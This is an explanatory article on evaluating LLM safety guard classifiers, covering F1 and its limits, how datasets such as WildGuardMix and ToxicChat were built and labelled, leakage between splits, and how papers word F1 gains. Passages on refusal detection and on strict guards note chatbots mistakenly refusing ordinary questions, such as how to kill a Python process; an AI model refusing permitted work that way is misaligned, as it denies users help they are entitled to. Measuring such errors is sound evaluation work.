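# Measuring F1 gains in LLM safety classifiers and judging what they show

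## What a safety classifier decides and what its F1 score counts

A guard model, also called a safety classifier, reads a message to a large language model (LLM), or the LLM's reply, and labels it harmful or safe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models as filters, in addition to any safety training the chatbot has had. Papers that introduce a new guard model usually present a gain in F1 on public test sets as evidence for it. F1 is a score from 0 to 1, often printed as 0 to 100, that combines the share of harmful messages the classifier catches with the share of its flagged messages that are actually harmful.

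*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. A year later, Meta released *Llama Guard* (2023), a small LLM further trained to classify user prompts and model responses using a list of risks. This design has become common. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards, and 11 of them were adapted LLMs.

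A guard can sit before the LLM, where it screens the prompt, or after it, where it screens the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that most production systems now have both. Responses need screening too because an innocent request can still lead to a harmful answer. The paper's example is a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The guard only supplies a signal, and the application decides whether to cut the response off, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

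A safety policy, the written rules behind the labels, defines what counts as harmful, and policies differ between guards. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories for prompts, including copyright violation and jailbreaks (attempts to override the LLM's instructions). *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's ShieldGemma covers only four.

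### The three tasks

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, separate three questions that a guard may answer about an exchange.

- Prompt harm: does the user ask for something harmful?
- Response harm: does the reply contain harmful content?
- Refusal: does the LLM decline to do what the user asked?

A response can be safe even when the request is harmful. If a user asks for arson techniques, a reply that declines or explains how investigators study fires is safe. Developers also need a separate refusal label to find out whether their LLM turns away people with ordinary questions. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, a correct answer and a mistaken refusal to assist with violence are both harmless, and only the refusal label distinguishes them.

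A published gain can be on any of the three tasks, so it helps to know which. The tasks differ in difficulty. On the test set that Rao and colleagues built, their guard scored 88.9 for prompt harm, 88.6 for refusal and only 75.4 for response harm. F1 is calculated the same way for all three, and the examples below use prompt harm.

### Training, validation and test splits

A split is a part of a dataset reserved for one use. Developers fit the model's weights on the training split and choose settings on the validation split. *PGuard* (2026), for instance, sets its decision thresholds, the scores above which it flags an item, on held-out validation data. The test split is for scoring the classifier after all these choices have been made.

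The separation matters because a model can memorise its training items, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Choosing settings causes a milder version of this problem. Someone who tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best has partly fitted the threshold to quirks of the items used to choose it. For example, the guard from Lenin and colleagues averages 83.6 over six benchmarks, but 83.3 on halves of the data held out from the search for its decision rule. The loss of 0.3 points (a point is one hundredth on the F1 scale) is small, but not negligible when WildGuard led GPT-4 on one test set by a single point, 88.9 to 87.9.

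Dataset makers often set the training and test splits themselves. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly divided the 10,166 items in *ToxicChat* into a training half and a test half. Ghosh and colleagues held out 1,984 of the 34,248 samples in Aegis 2.0 for testing. They used stratified sampling, which draws from each group separately so that the test set keeps the same mix of groups as the full dataset.

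### Four counts and four rates

Take a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, and a classifier that gets four fifths of each right.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 800 true positives (TP) | 200 false negatives (FN) |
| Labelled safe | 200 false positives (FP) | 800 true negatives (TN) |

A false negative is a miss and a false positive is a false alarm. "Harmful" and "safe" here mean whatever the dataset's labels say, right or wrong. Four rates follow from the counts:

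- Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.
- Recall is the share of items labelled harmful that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items labelled safe that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.80.

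The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The reciprocal of precision is (TP + FP) / TP and that of recall is (TP + FN) / TP. Adding them gives (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, and dividing 2 by that sum gives the form that is easiest to work with:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so excellent precision cannot make up for terrible recall. When Lin and colleagues ran existing tools on ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of those is 48, but the F1 was 20.6. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, had the opposite problem, with a precision of 6.3%, a recall of 77.3% and an F1 of 11.6. Both F1 scores are bad, but they don't show that OpenAI's service missed about 88% of the toxic messages, while about 94%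 of the messages HateBERT flagged were not toxic.

### What F1 leaves out

True negatives do not appear in the formula. Add 8,000 more safe prompts to the test set above and suppose that the classifier correctly passes every one. Its FPR falls from 20% to 2.2%, a huge improvement for the people using the service, and its F1 is still 0.80. (Had it flagged some of the new prompts, F1 would have dropped, which is how the share of harmful items comes to affect the score.)

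Misses and false alarms do count in F1, and each adds one to the denominator. Correcting a miss also creates a true positive, so it raises F1 more than removing a false alarm does. In the table above, correcting one miss raises F1 by 0.0006, and removing one false alarm raises it by 0.0004. This three-to-two ratio follows from the F1 formula and was not chosen to suit a deployment.

As a result, very different classifiers can tie. All three of these score 0.80 on the same 2,000 prompts:

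| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 900 | 100 | 350 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Lenient | 700 | 300 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The strict guard might well suit a chatbot for children. But a guard that blocks a third of legitimate questions would be close to useless for nurses asking about overdose thresholds, or for engineers asking how an exploit works so they can patch it.

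Real guards can also have nearly equal F1 scores but different error rates. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-4B had an F1 of 0.756 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety had 0.761, but Qwen3Guard's recall was 84% and Nemotron's was 77%. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 2,900 more of the 43,393 harmful prompts and raised about 5,300 more false alarms, for an FPR of roughly 46%, against 31% for Nemotron.

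Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than flagging safe content. That is reasonable when comparing a single miss with a single false alarm, but it doesn't justify ranking guards by recall. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. And because most real messages are safe, false alarms can do more total harm than misses, even if each one does little.

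Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, puts the trade-off into a formula. If π is the share of harmful messages in the traffic and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost per message is

cost = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × (1 − recall)

Both classifiers above have an F1 of 0.80 on the test set, but which one is better in use depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If a false alarm counts as 1 point and a miss as 10, then with 5% harmful traffic the strict classifier averages 0.38 points per message and the lenient one 0.20. With 50% harmful traffic, the strict one averages 0.68 and the lenient one 1.53.

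Hu found the same thing with general-purpose LLMs used as moderators. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and had a macro-F1 (the average of the harmful-class and safe-class F1 scores) of 0.64, against 0.86 for Qwen2.5-32B. But if 5% of content is harmful and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo makes fewer errors overall, because it flagged only 10% of benign items where Qwen flagged 19%. A deployer who knows roughly how much of their traffic is harmful and how serious a miss is should therefore look at recall and FPR separately, and use F1 as a first filter at most.

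### Why papers report F1 and not accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, (TP + TN) / all items. It is also 0.80 in the first table. Accuracy is not very misleading on a balanced test set, but it becomes so when harmful items are rare. In a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic, Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of items broke any rule. A classifier that never flags anything would be 96.6% accurate on that sample, but its recall, and therefore its F1, would be zero.

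They ran into the problem when auditing their human annotators. Agreement between annotator and auditor could be "arbitrarily high due to the abundance of true negatives", so they computed F1 on a chosen sample of likely violations instead. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Chinese text, gives much the same reason for choosing F1 over accuracy. So the field adopted F1 because it ignores true negatives, which is also why it doesn't show a guard's FPR.

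F1 is also practical because it needs only a yes or no for each item. The main alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), summarises performance over all thresholds and needs a numerical score for each item. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures but leaves AUPRC blank for the models whose output probabilities were unavailable.

### The usual prompt benchmarks

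Papers on prompt harm repeatedly use the same seven English test sets, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 for each. The prompt counts below are the ones Rao and colleagues used, except for Aegis 2.0.

- ToxicChat has 2,853 prompts that real people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, 362 of them harmful.
- OpenAI Moderation, which Markov and colleagues released with their paper, has 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's own categories, 522 of them harmful.
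- Aegis has 359 prompts with human labels, 233 of them harmful, taken from an existing dataset of human preferences about harmlessness.
- Aegis 2.0 is its successor, with a revised list of risks and a test split of 1,984 samples.
- SimpleSafetyTests, by Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, has 100 handwritten and blatantly harmful prompts, meant for testing LLMs rather than guards.
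- HarmBench has 239 harmful prompts, originally for testing whether LLMs withstand jailbreaks.
- WildGuardTest has 1,756 mostly synthetic prompts, 810 of them harmful, including both harmful and harmless requests rewritten in the style of a jailbreak.

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no safe prompts, so a guard cannot produce a false positive and F1 depends on recall alone. An F1 score means little without the name of the test set. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, ShieldGemma-27B beats WildGuard-7B on ToxicChat (72.9 to 70.8) and OpenAI Moderation (80.5 to 72.1), but loses to it on WildGuardTest (54.3 to 88.9), which came from the same process as much of WildGuard's training data.

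## Finding out how the training and test sets were built

A guard can score higher on test data made like its training data, and how much higher depends on who wrote the items, who labelled them, and how the makers kept the two sets apart. Papers tend to scatter these details between the main text and the appendices. WildGuardMix, which contains both WildGuard's training set and WildGuardTest, is a good example because Rao and colleagues describe it at length and later guards were trained on it.

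### The training set

The training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response.

| Part | Items | Who wrote the prompts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, direct | 31,523 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 40,356 | An automated pipeline that rewrites direct prompts as jailbreaks | GPT-4 |
| Synthetic, "complex responses" | 3,501 | Mostly reused direct prompts | The instructions to GPT-4, which wrote most of the replies |
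| Real user chats | 1,888 | Users of public chatbots | OpenAI's Moderation API |
| Older safety datasets | 9,491 | Human annotators in earlier projects | GPT-4 |

About 87% of the training set is therefore synthetic. For the direct harmful prompts, the researchers defined 13 kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and leaks of private information, and listed narrower topics under each by hand. GPT-4 then took one topic at a time and wrote requests that a chatbot should refuse. A script removed prompts that shared too many word sequences with others. GPT-4 also wrote harmless questions about sensitive subjects and harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*.

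The adversarial prompts are versions of these direct prompts, both harmful and harmless. A method called WildTeaming collects jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, then rewrites each prompt to use two to seven of them, chosen at random.

The researchers got responses by sending prompts to a set of LLMs with an added sentence asking the model either to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 labelled the results on all three tasks, and the researchers re-sorted items whose labels did not match the intended ones. The final data contains 17,821 synthetic prompts that each appear twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer. An early classifier kept misjudging certain replies, mostly ones that help the user but attach warnings, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more of them as the complex responses.

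The real chats are 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Their labels may be unreliable because they come from OpenAI's moderation service, which missed about 88% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. If it missed the same share here, and chats in these logs are harmful about as often as those in ToxicChat, then about 6% of the "harmless" chats are harmful. The harmful half contains only the kinds of harm that the service recognises.

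People wrote the older prompts, but according to an appendix, GPT-4 assigned their harm labels too. So none of the harm labels in the training set come from human annotators, and a guard trained on it learns mostly to predict the labels GPT-4 would assign.

### The 500-item audit

Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human labels on a sample of 500 items. The annotators' majority vote matched GPT-4's label on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's labels are high quality.

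That seems fair for prompt harm and refusal. For response harm, though, the labels matched the vote on only 82% of the 500 sampled items, with a margin of error of about three points either way. Even that match rate could be almost no evidence that the labels are good. In the test set, 17% of responses are harmful, so if the audited items had the same mix, a labeller who called every response safe would have matched the vote on 83% of them.

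The audit also covered only the main synthetic data. Rao and colleagues considered an audit unnecessary for the complex responses, the real chats and the older prompts, which together total 14,880 items. Skipping it is hard to defend for the real chats, given how much harm the labelling service misses.

### The test set

WildGuardTest starts from 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the synthetic direct and adversarial data, with no real chats or older prompts. It covers the same kinds of harm as most of the training set and uses the same prompt writer, jailbreak tactics and responding models.

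Human annotators, however, supplied the labels. Rao and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of the items in a screening task. Three annotators judged each pair independently, giving a separate answer for each of the three tasks, and they could choose "unsure". The researchers used the majority answer as the label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed.

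GPT-4 then labelled the test set as well, and the researchers inspected the items where it disagreed with the annotators. This catches careless mistakes, but it misses errors that GPT-4 and the annotators share, and every label the researchers flip moves towards GPT-4's answer. The check may therefore slightly favour GPT-4 and any guard that learned from its labels. On this test set, GPT-4 and one such guard hold the top two places for prompt harm.

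The size of the test set is unclear. The researchers started from 1,725 pairs and removed some, yet their benchmark statistics list 1,756 prompts with a harm label, and their breakdown by category adds up to 1,699. The number of harmful prompts is 810 by one count and 754 by the other. Anyone recomputing a score will need to count the labels in the released file.

### What the kappa figures mean

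Rao and colleagues report how well the three annotators agreed as Fleiss' kappa: 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two annotators, picked at random, gave the same item the same label. Expected agreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset match. If a share p of the labels is "harmful", expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

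For prompt harm, the benchmark statistics show that 46% of the prompts are harmful, so p is 0.46 and expected agreement is 0.46² + 0.54² = 0.50. A kappa of 0.55 then implies an observed agreement of 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50, or about 78%. The same arithmetic works for the other tasks. It can also be used to calculate kappa from observed agreement for ToxicChat, whose four annotators agreed on 96.11% of a trial set of 720 prompts, with 7.22% toxic. The figures marked with an asterisk are calculated, and are approximate because they use the final labels in place of individual votes, leave out the "unsure" answers, and treat ToxicChat's figure as agreement between pairs of annotators.

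| Labels | Share harmful (or refusals) | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, prompt harm | 46% | 78%* | 0.55 |
| WildGuardTest, response harm | 17% | 86%* | 0.50 |
| WildGuardTest, refusal | 34% | 88%* | 0.72 |
| ToxicChat, trial set | 7% | 96% | 0.71* |

Annotators agreed more often on response harm than on prompt harm, but the kappa for response harm is lower because most responses are harmless, so much of the agreement could occur by chance. After correcting for chance, ToxicChat's 96% agreement is about as good as the 88% for refusal. Agreement percentages from different datasets are comparable only if the base rates are similar.

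Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are usually called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Careful annotators may still reach only a moderate kappa when prompts are hard to judge. Nearly half of the prompts in WildGuardTest are adversarial, and many of those were written to hide what the user wants.

Majority voting also corrects some of the annotators' errors. If annotators erred independently, and equally often in both directions, 78% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time and the majority about 95%. But annotators tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, so the vote alone, before the check against GPT-4, is probably right less than 95% of the time.

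### How later papers describe the labels

Papers that merely use a dataset can be unreliable sources on how it was built. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, train a small guard on WildGuardTrain and call its labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal "human-annotated", but this is true only of the test set. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists WildGuard's data as collected and annotated, without mentioning that most of it is synthetic. Ghosh and colleagues, in their comparison of datasets, correctly mark the training set as not labelled by humans and note that GPT-4 generated 85% of it.

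The error changes what a result means. GLiGuard learned GPT-4's judgements of harm, so its F1 on WildGuardTest shows how well a model trained on those judgements agrees with human labels. If people had labelled the training data, the score would show how well a small model can learn human judgements.

### Four other datasets

The next table compares WildGuardMix with four datasets built in other ways. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains questions and answers, with harm labels on the answers. Its row follows the description by Rao and colleagues, who used its test split. PolicyGuardBench, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), is about AI agents that operate websites. Each item pairs a log of an agent's actions with a written rule and is labeled by whether the agent broke the rule.

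| Dataset | Source of the items | Labeller | Size | Share harmful | How the makers split it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Mostly GPT-4; some real chats and older prompts in training | GPT-4 and a moderation API (training); three people per item (test) | 86,759 training items, about 1,750 test items | 53% of training prompts, 46% of test prompts | Test set from the synthetic data only |
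| ToxicChat | Real prompts to the Vicuna demo | Four researchers; an automatic filter for clearly harmless prompts | 10,166 | 7.1% overall, 12.7% of the test prompts that count | Random halves |
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts from four existing datasets, responses from two LLMs | 12 people; three LLMs for some responses | 34,248 | – | Stratified sample of 1,984 for testing |
| BeaverTails | Mostly prompts from an existing red-teaming set, responses from Alpaca-7B | People | About 33,400 items in the test split | 57% of a test sample of 3,021 | Fixed test split |
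| PolicyGuardBench | Web agents' action logs, rules from GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B; people for doubtful cases | 59,997 | 42.4% break the rule | 80% training, 20% test, by action log |

Only ToxicChat approximates the mix of real traffic, but its scored test set has a larger share of harmful prompts. Lin and colleagues first ran prompts through Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, and assumed that everything below a very low score was harmless. In their trial, this reduced the labelling by about 60% and missed only one in 48 toxic prompts. But they calculate F1 only on the prompts that people labelled, which leaves out the easiest harmless prompts and raises the harmful share of the usual test set to 12.7%.

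The 12 annotators for Aegis 2.0 judged whole dialogues, with about 74% agreement, and Ghosh and colleagues derived separate labels for prompts and responses afterwards. Each prompt gets its dialogue's label, so a harmless opening prompt can be labelled unsafe because of what followed. The response is labelled safe if the dialogue was. Otherwise, three LLMs vote on whether the response itself was harmful, since it might have been a refusal. Ghosh and colleagues chose those LLMs and their instructions by how well the resulting labels correlated with WildGuard's. A guard's score on Aegis 2.0 responses therefore partly measures its agreement with WildGuard, which itself learned from GPT-4.

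Simple arithmetic can also suggest which items people labelled. The annotators made 86,736 annotations, at least three per item, so they labelled at most 28,912 items. That is roughly the full dataset minus the 5,200 refusals that the researchers had an LLM write, so people probably never labelled those. The table has a dash for the share of harmful items because that share is best counted from the released file.

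For PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues had people label a first batch, then used gpt-oss-120B to imitate their labelling, and people reviewed cases where the model was unsure or inconsistent. When people independently relabelled 287 items, they agreed with the benchmark on 89.8% (a kappa of about 0.79). The 42.4% violation rate is a design choice, because the researchers picked the items from a pool of 314,556 partly to balance the labels. The stated sizes of 49,997 training and 12,000 test items add up to 2,000 more than the dataset contains. An 80/20 split would give about 48,000 and 12,000, so the training figure is probably a typo.

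### Shared ancestors

Datasets with different names often contain the same material. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, supplied prompts to WildGuardTrain, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails. WildGuardTrain took 3,099 of its prompts from the training set of the first Aegis. This overlap affects scores. When Rao and colleagues left the older annotator-written prompts out of training, their guard's F1 on Aegis fell from 89.4 to 79.4.

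Sometimes the overlap is deliberate. *HaloGuard 1.0* generated its training prompts in the style of examples from a pool that included 49,550 records from WildGuard, 30,006 from the Aegis 2.0 training split and 5,082 from the ToxicChat training split. It used only published training splits, which is legitimate, but its results on the corresponding test sets don't measure performance on unseen datasets.

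### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test items reaches the classifier during training. The obvious form is an identical prompt in both sets, which a search for duplicates will find. Related items are harder to catch. A direct request, its rewrite as a role-play scenario and its Swahili translation have almost no words in common, but a classifier trained on one is more likely to label the others correctly.

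Many safety datasets are full of such families, because rewriting items is an easy way to get more data. For example, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had LLMs write unsafe items for *Poly-Guard*, and then a safe counterpart on the same topic for each. They also turned items into several formats, including statements, questions and conversations. Their dataset is meant for testing, but anyone who trained on a random part of it and tested on the rest would have related items in both sets.

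A random split separates families almost by design. If a share t of the items goes into training, a test item with k relatives has at least one of them in the training set with probability

1 − (1 − t)^k

If a random split puts 80% of the data in training, the chance that a test item has at least one relative there is 80% for an item with one relative and over 99% for an item with three. In PolicyGuardBench, 733 action logs produce 59,997 items, so each log appears in about 82 of them. Under a random split, practically every log in the test set would also be in training. This is why Wen and colleagues assign each log entirely to either the training set or the test set. They don't describe doing the same for the 2,195 rules, which appear in about 27 items each. Most rules are therefore probably in both sets, and a model could learn that agents usually break a particular rule without learning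 to read the log.

How leakage affects the score depends on the labels. If the related examples have the same label, as translations do, leakage raises the score because remembering the topic is enough. If they have opposite labels, as in a contrast pair, leakage could lower or raise the score. A classifier that remembers the harmful version may wrongly flag the harmless one, which lowers the score, or it may have learned a quirk of wording that separates the two, which raises it. In both cases the score is a weaker measure of how the classifier would handle a topic that wasn't in its training data.

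*HaloGuard 1.0* deals with the problem by splitting the data by family. The developers call a family a component, and it contains everything that descends from one idea:

- the original prompt;
- its counterfactual, a prompt on the same topic and with similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose;
- versions of either one with jailbreak framings, encodings such as Base64, or unusual formatting;
- all translations, into up to 46 languages.

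The software assigns each whole component to training, evaluation or test using a hash, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input. Anyone with the same list of records and settings therefore gets the same split. The split has 1,227,290 training records, 21,710 evaluation records and 10,451 test records. Translations make up 62% of the training and evaluation records combined, so splitting individual records at random would have put a very large number of texts in one set and their translations in another.

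This is a good remedy, and it takes almost no extra work if the developers record which items belong together when they create them. But the test records still come from the same generator and the same list of 2,940 subcategories, which covers both harmful and harmless prompts, so this remains an own test split. A classifier also tends to get variants of one prompt all right or all wrong, so 10,451 test records carry less information than 10,451 independent prompts would.

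WildGuardMix has the same kind of families: direct prompts with their jailbreak rewrites, and prompts that appear with both a refusal and an answer. Rao and colleagues describe removing direct harmful prompts with similar wording, but they don't describe a rule for keeping a prompt and its rewrites on the same side of the split. Leakage is therefore possible, and someone could check the released data for it. A search for matching text would miss most rewrites, so the practical method is to find the training prompts closest in meaning to each test prompt and have a person or an LLM judge whether they make the same underlying request.

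### Questions to ask of a dataset paper

Three questions cover most of what a reader needs to find out about how the training and test sets were built, and they are useful even for a dataset that looks reassuring at first, such as GuardZoo. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* and describe it as a unified, human-annotated benchmark of 32,460 items.

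- **Who wrote the items?** The answer should name the people, the chat logs or the model behind each part, with counts. GuardZoo combines samples from nine existing datasets, including all five in the table above. Its largest source is Aegis 2.0, with 9,219 items, followed by WildGuardMix with 6,939, so the questions about those datasets' prompts carry over.
- **Who labelled them?** It helps to ask this separately for training and test data, and for prompts and responses. In GuardZoo, three LLMs labelled everything first, and Mo and colleagues accepted their answer whenever all three agreed. That settled 20,133 items, or 62%. People decided only the remaining 12,327, so "human-annotated" describes a minority of the labels, and any mistake that all three LLMs made is still there.
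- **What do the test and training data share?** They can share prompts, families of prompts, a generator, a labeller or an older source dataset. Mo and colleagues keep all of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of training, which gives them a test on other sources. They divide the remaining seven sources 80/20. That pool includes 1,000 items from PolicyGuardBench, and unless the 80/20 division also keeps each action log on one side, it undoes the precaution that Wen and colleagues took.

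## Working out what a percentage gain in F1 means

"5% better F1" can mean three things. If the old classifier scored 0.80, the new one might score 0.85 (a gain of five percentage points), 0.84 (a gain of 5% of the old score) or 0.81 (a gain of 5% of the gap between the old score and a perfect 1.0). Papers often don't specify which, but anyone who has both scores can work it out.

### Points, relative gain and error reduction

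| Reading | Formula | From 0.80 to 0.84 | What "5% better" than 0.80 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 100 × (new − old) | 4 points | 0.85 |
| Relative gain | (new − old) / old | 5% | 0.84 |
| Error reduction | (new − old) / (1 − old) | 20% | 0.81 |

Points are the safest of the three because their size doesn't depend on how good the baseline was. A relative gain always looks bigger than the same gain in points, slightly bigger for a good baseline and much bigger for a poor one. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) uses the relative formula but averages the scores over several runs before dividing, because slight changes in a small baseline can produce very large percentages. Guard benchmarks have baselines that small. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard and a test set for finance, medicine and law. On prompts, its guard scores 93.3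 and OpenAI's moderation service scores 0.5, a lead of 92.8 points, or 18,560%.

Error reduction is the fraction of the gap between the old score and a perfect score that the new classifier closes, so the same gain looks larger when the old score is already high. A one-point gain in accuracy removes 2.5% of the errors of a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time, but 50% of the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time. *ProBoost* (2022) argues for a measure of this kind because gains are harder to get when the score is already high.

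Relative error reduction works well when the remaining errors can be counted. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving its verdict. Its detection rate on 282 jailbreak prompts rose from 89.7% to 98.2%. The guard missed 29 prompts before the change and 5 after, so they correctly call this an 82.5% relative reduction in successful attacks. The same change is a gain of 8.5 percentage points in detection, or 9.5% in relative terms.

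### The WildGuard claims, recomputed

The abstract of the WildGuard paper reports gains of up to 26.4% on refusal detection over open models and up to 3.9% on prompt harm over GPT-4, but the two figures are on different scales. The table recomputes these and four other claims by Rao and colleagues, with the reading that matches each claim in bold.

| Claim | WildGuard | Baseline | Points | Relative gain | Error reduction |
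|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.4%, refusal | 88.6 | 70.1 (LibrAI-LongFormer-ref) | 18.5 | **26.4%** | 61.9% |
| 21.2%, refusal | 88.6 | 73.1 (HarmBench-Llama) | 15.5 | **21.2%** | 57.6% |
| 11.0%, adversarial prompts | 85.5 | 74.5 (Aegis-Guard-D) | **11.0** | 14.8% | 43.1% |
| 3.9%, adversarial prompts | 85.5 | 81.6 (GPT-4) | **3.9** | 4.8% | 21.2% |
| 1.8%, average of public prompt benchmarks | 86.1 | 84.6 (GPT-4) | 1.5 | **1.8%** | 9.7% |
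| 1.1%, all WildGuardTest prompts | 88.9 | 87.9 (GPT-4) | 1.0 | **1.1%** | 8.3% |

The last four claims come from a single paragraph, which switches from relative gains to points between sentences. The switch seems careless rather than promotional, since relative gains would have made the two adversarial results look better, but it misleads anyone who compares the numbers. The figures of 21.2% and 11.0% make WildGuard's lead over the best open model look about twice as large on refusals as on adversarial prompts. It is about 1.4 times as large if both gains are relative or both are in points.

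The quickest way to tell whether a claimed F1 gain is in percentage points or relative to the old score is to subtract the old score from the new one. If the difference equals the claimed percentage, the gain is in points. If not, dividing the difference by the old score shows whether the gain is relative. For small gains over a high baseline score, the two figures are nearly equal, and rounding can make them impossible to tell apart.

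### What "up to" selects

A paper that reports a gain of "up to" some percentage can use the task, subset and baseline that give the largest number. Compared with the strongest open model on each task of WildGuardTest, WildGuard's F1 was 21.2% higher for refusal, its best task, and 13.2% higher for prompt harm, but 1.8% lower for response harm, all in relative terms.

To get from 21.2% to 26.4%, Rao and colleagues used a weaker baseline, LibrAI-LongFormer-ref. They had a reason, which is that it was the only existing open model that explicitly classified refusals. Still, the choice of baseline largely sets the size of a relative gain. WildGuard's refusal score of 88.6 is:

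- 4.1% below GPT-4;
- 21.2% above HarmBench-Llama;
- 26.4% above LibrAI-LongFormer-ref;
- 72% above the first Llama Guard;
- 112% above Aegis-Guard-D.

Several of these baselines were built only to judge harm, not to detect refusals, so Rao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal whenever one of these guards called it safe. This wrongly counts a helpful answer to a harmless question as a refusal. To be fairer to these guards, the researchers also scored refusals on harmful prompts alone, where a safe response usually is a refusal. On those prompts, HarmBench-Llama gets 89.8 and WildGuard 94.0, so WildGuard's lead shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.2. Much of the 21.2% gain therefore seems to come from comparing a refusal detector with a model built to judge harm.

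A gain reported as "up to" some figure is sometimes not the largest gain. Choi and colleagues say their guard beats WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. Both figures are differences in percentage points (93.3 against 84.4, and 92.7 against 77.4) for the three fields combined. In medicine alone, the leads are larger, at 10.2 and 23.4 points.

WildGuard is the strongest baseline in their comparison for prompts, but Aegis-Guard-D is the strongest for responses, with a score of 87.2. The new guard's lead over the best existing guard on responses is therefore 5.5 points, about a third of the advertised 15.3. The larger figure is enough for a reader comparing the new guard only with WildGuard, but someone choosing among all the available guards needs the 5.5.

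### How other papers word their gains

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides. According to the abstract, it beats Llama Guard 3 by 20.84% and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning by 5.74% on average F1 over the three tasks. GuardReasoner averages 84.09 and Llama Guard 3 averages 63.25, so the 20.84 is a difference in points, and the relative gain is 32.9%.

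The other figure, 5.74, fits neither reading. GPT-4o averages 78.62, so GuardReasoner is ahead by 5.47 points, or 7.0%. Most likely someone swapped the last two digits of 5.47. The error is small, but it appears in both the abstract and the text, and subtracting one average from the other is enough to find it.

The choice of baseline matters more. GuardReasoner leads Llama Guard 3 by 20.84 points on this average, but it leads WildGuard, the best of the other models at 81.96, by only 2.13. The abstract doesn't mention WildGuard. Much of the lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from refusal detection, which that model wasn't built for. The lead is 33.6 points on refusals, compared with 12.6 on prompt harm and 16.3 on response harm.

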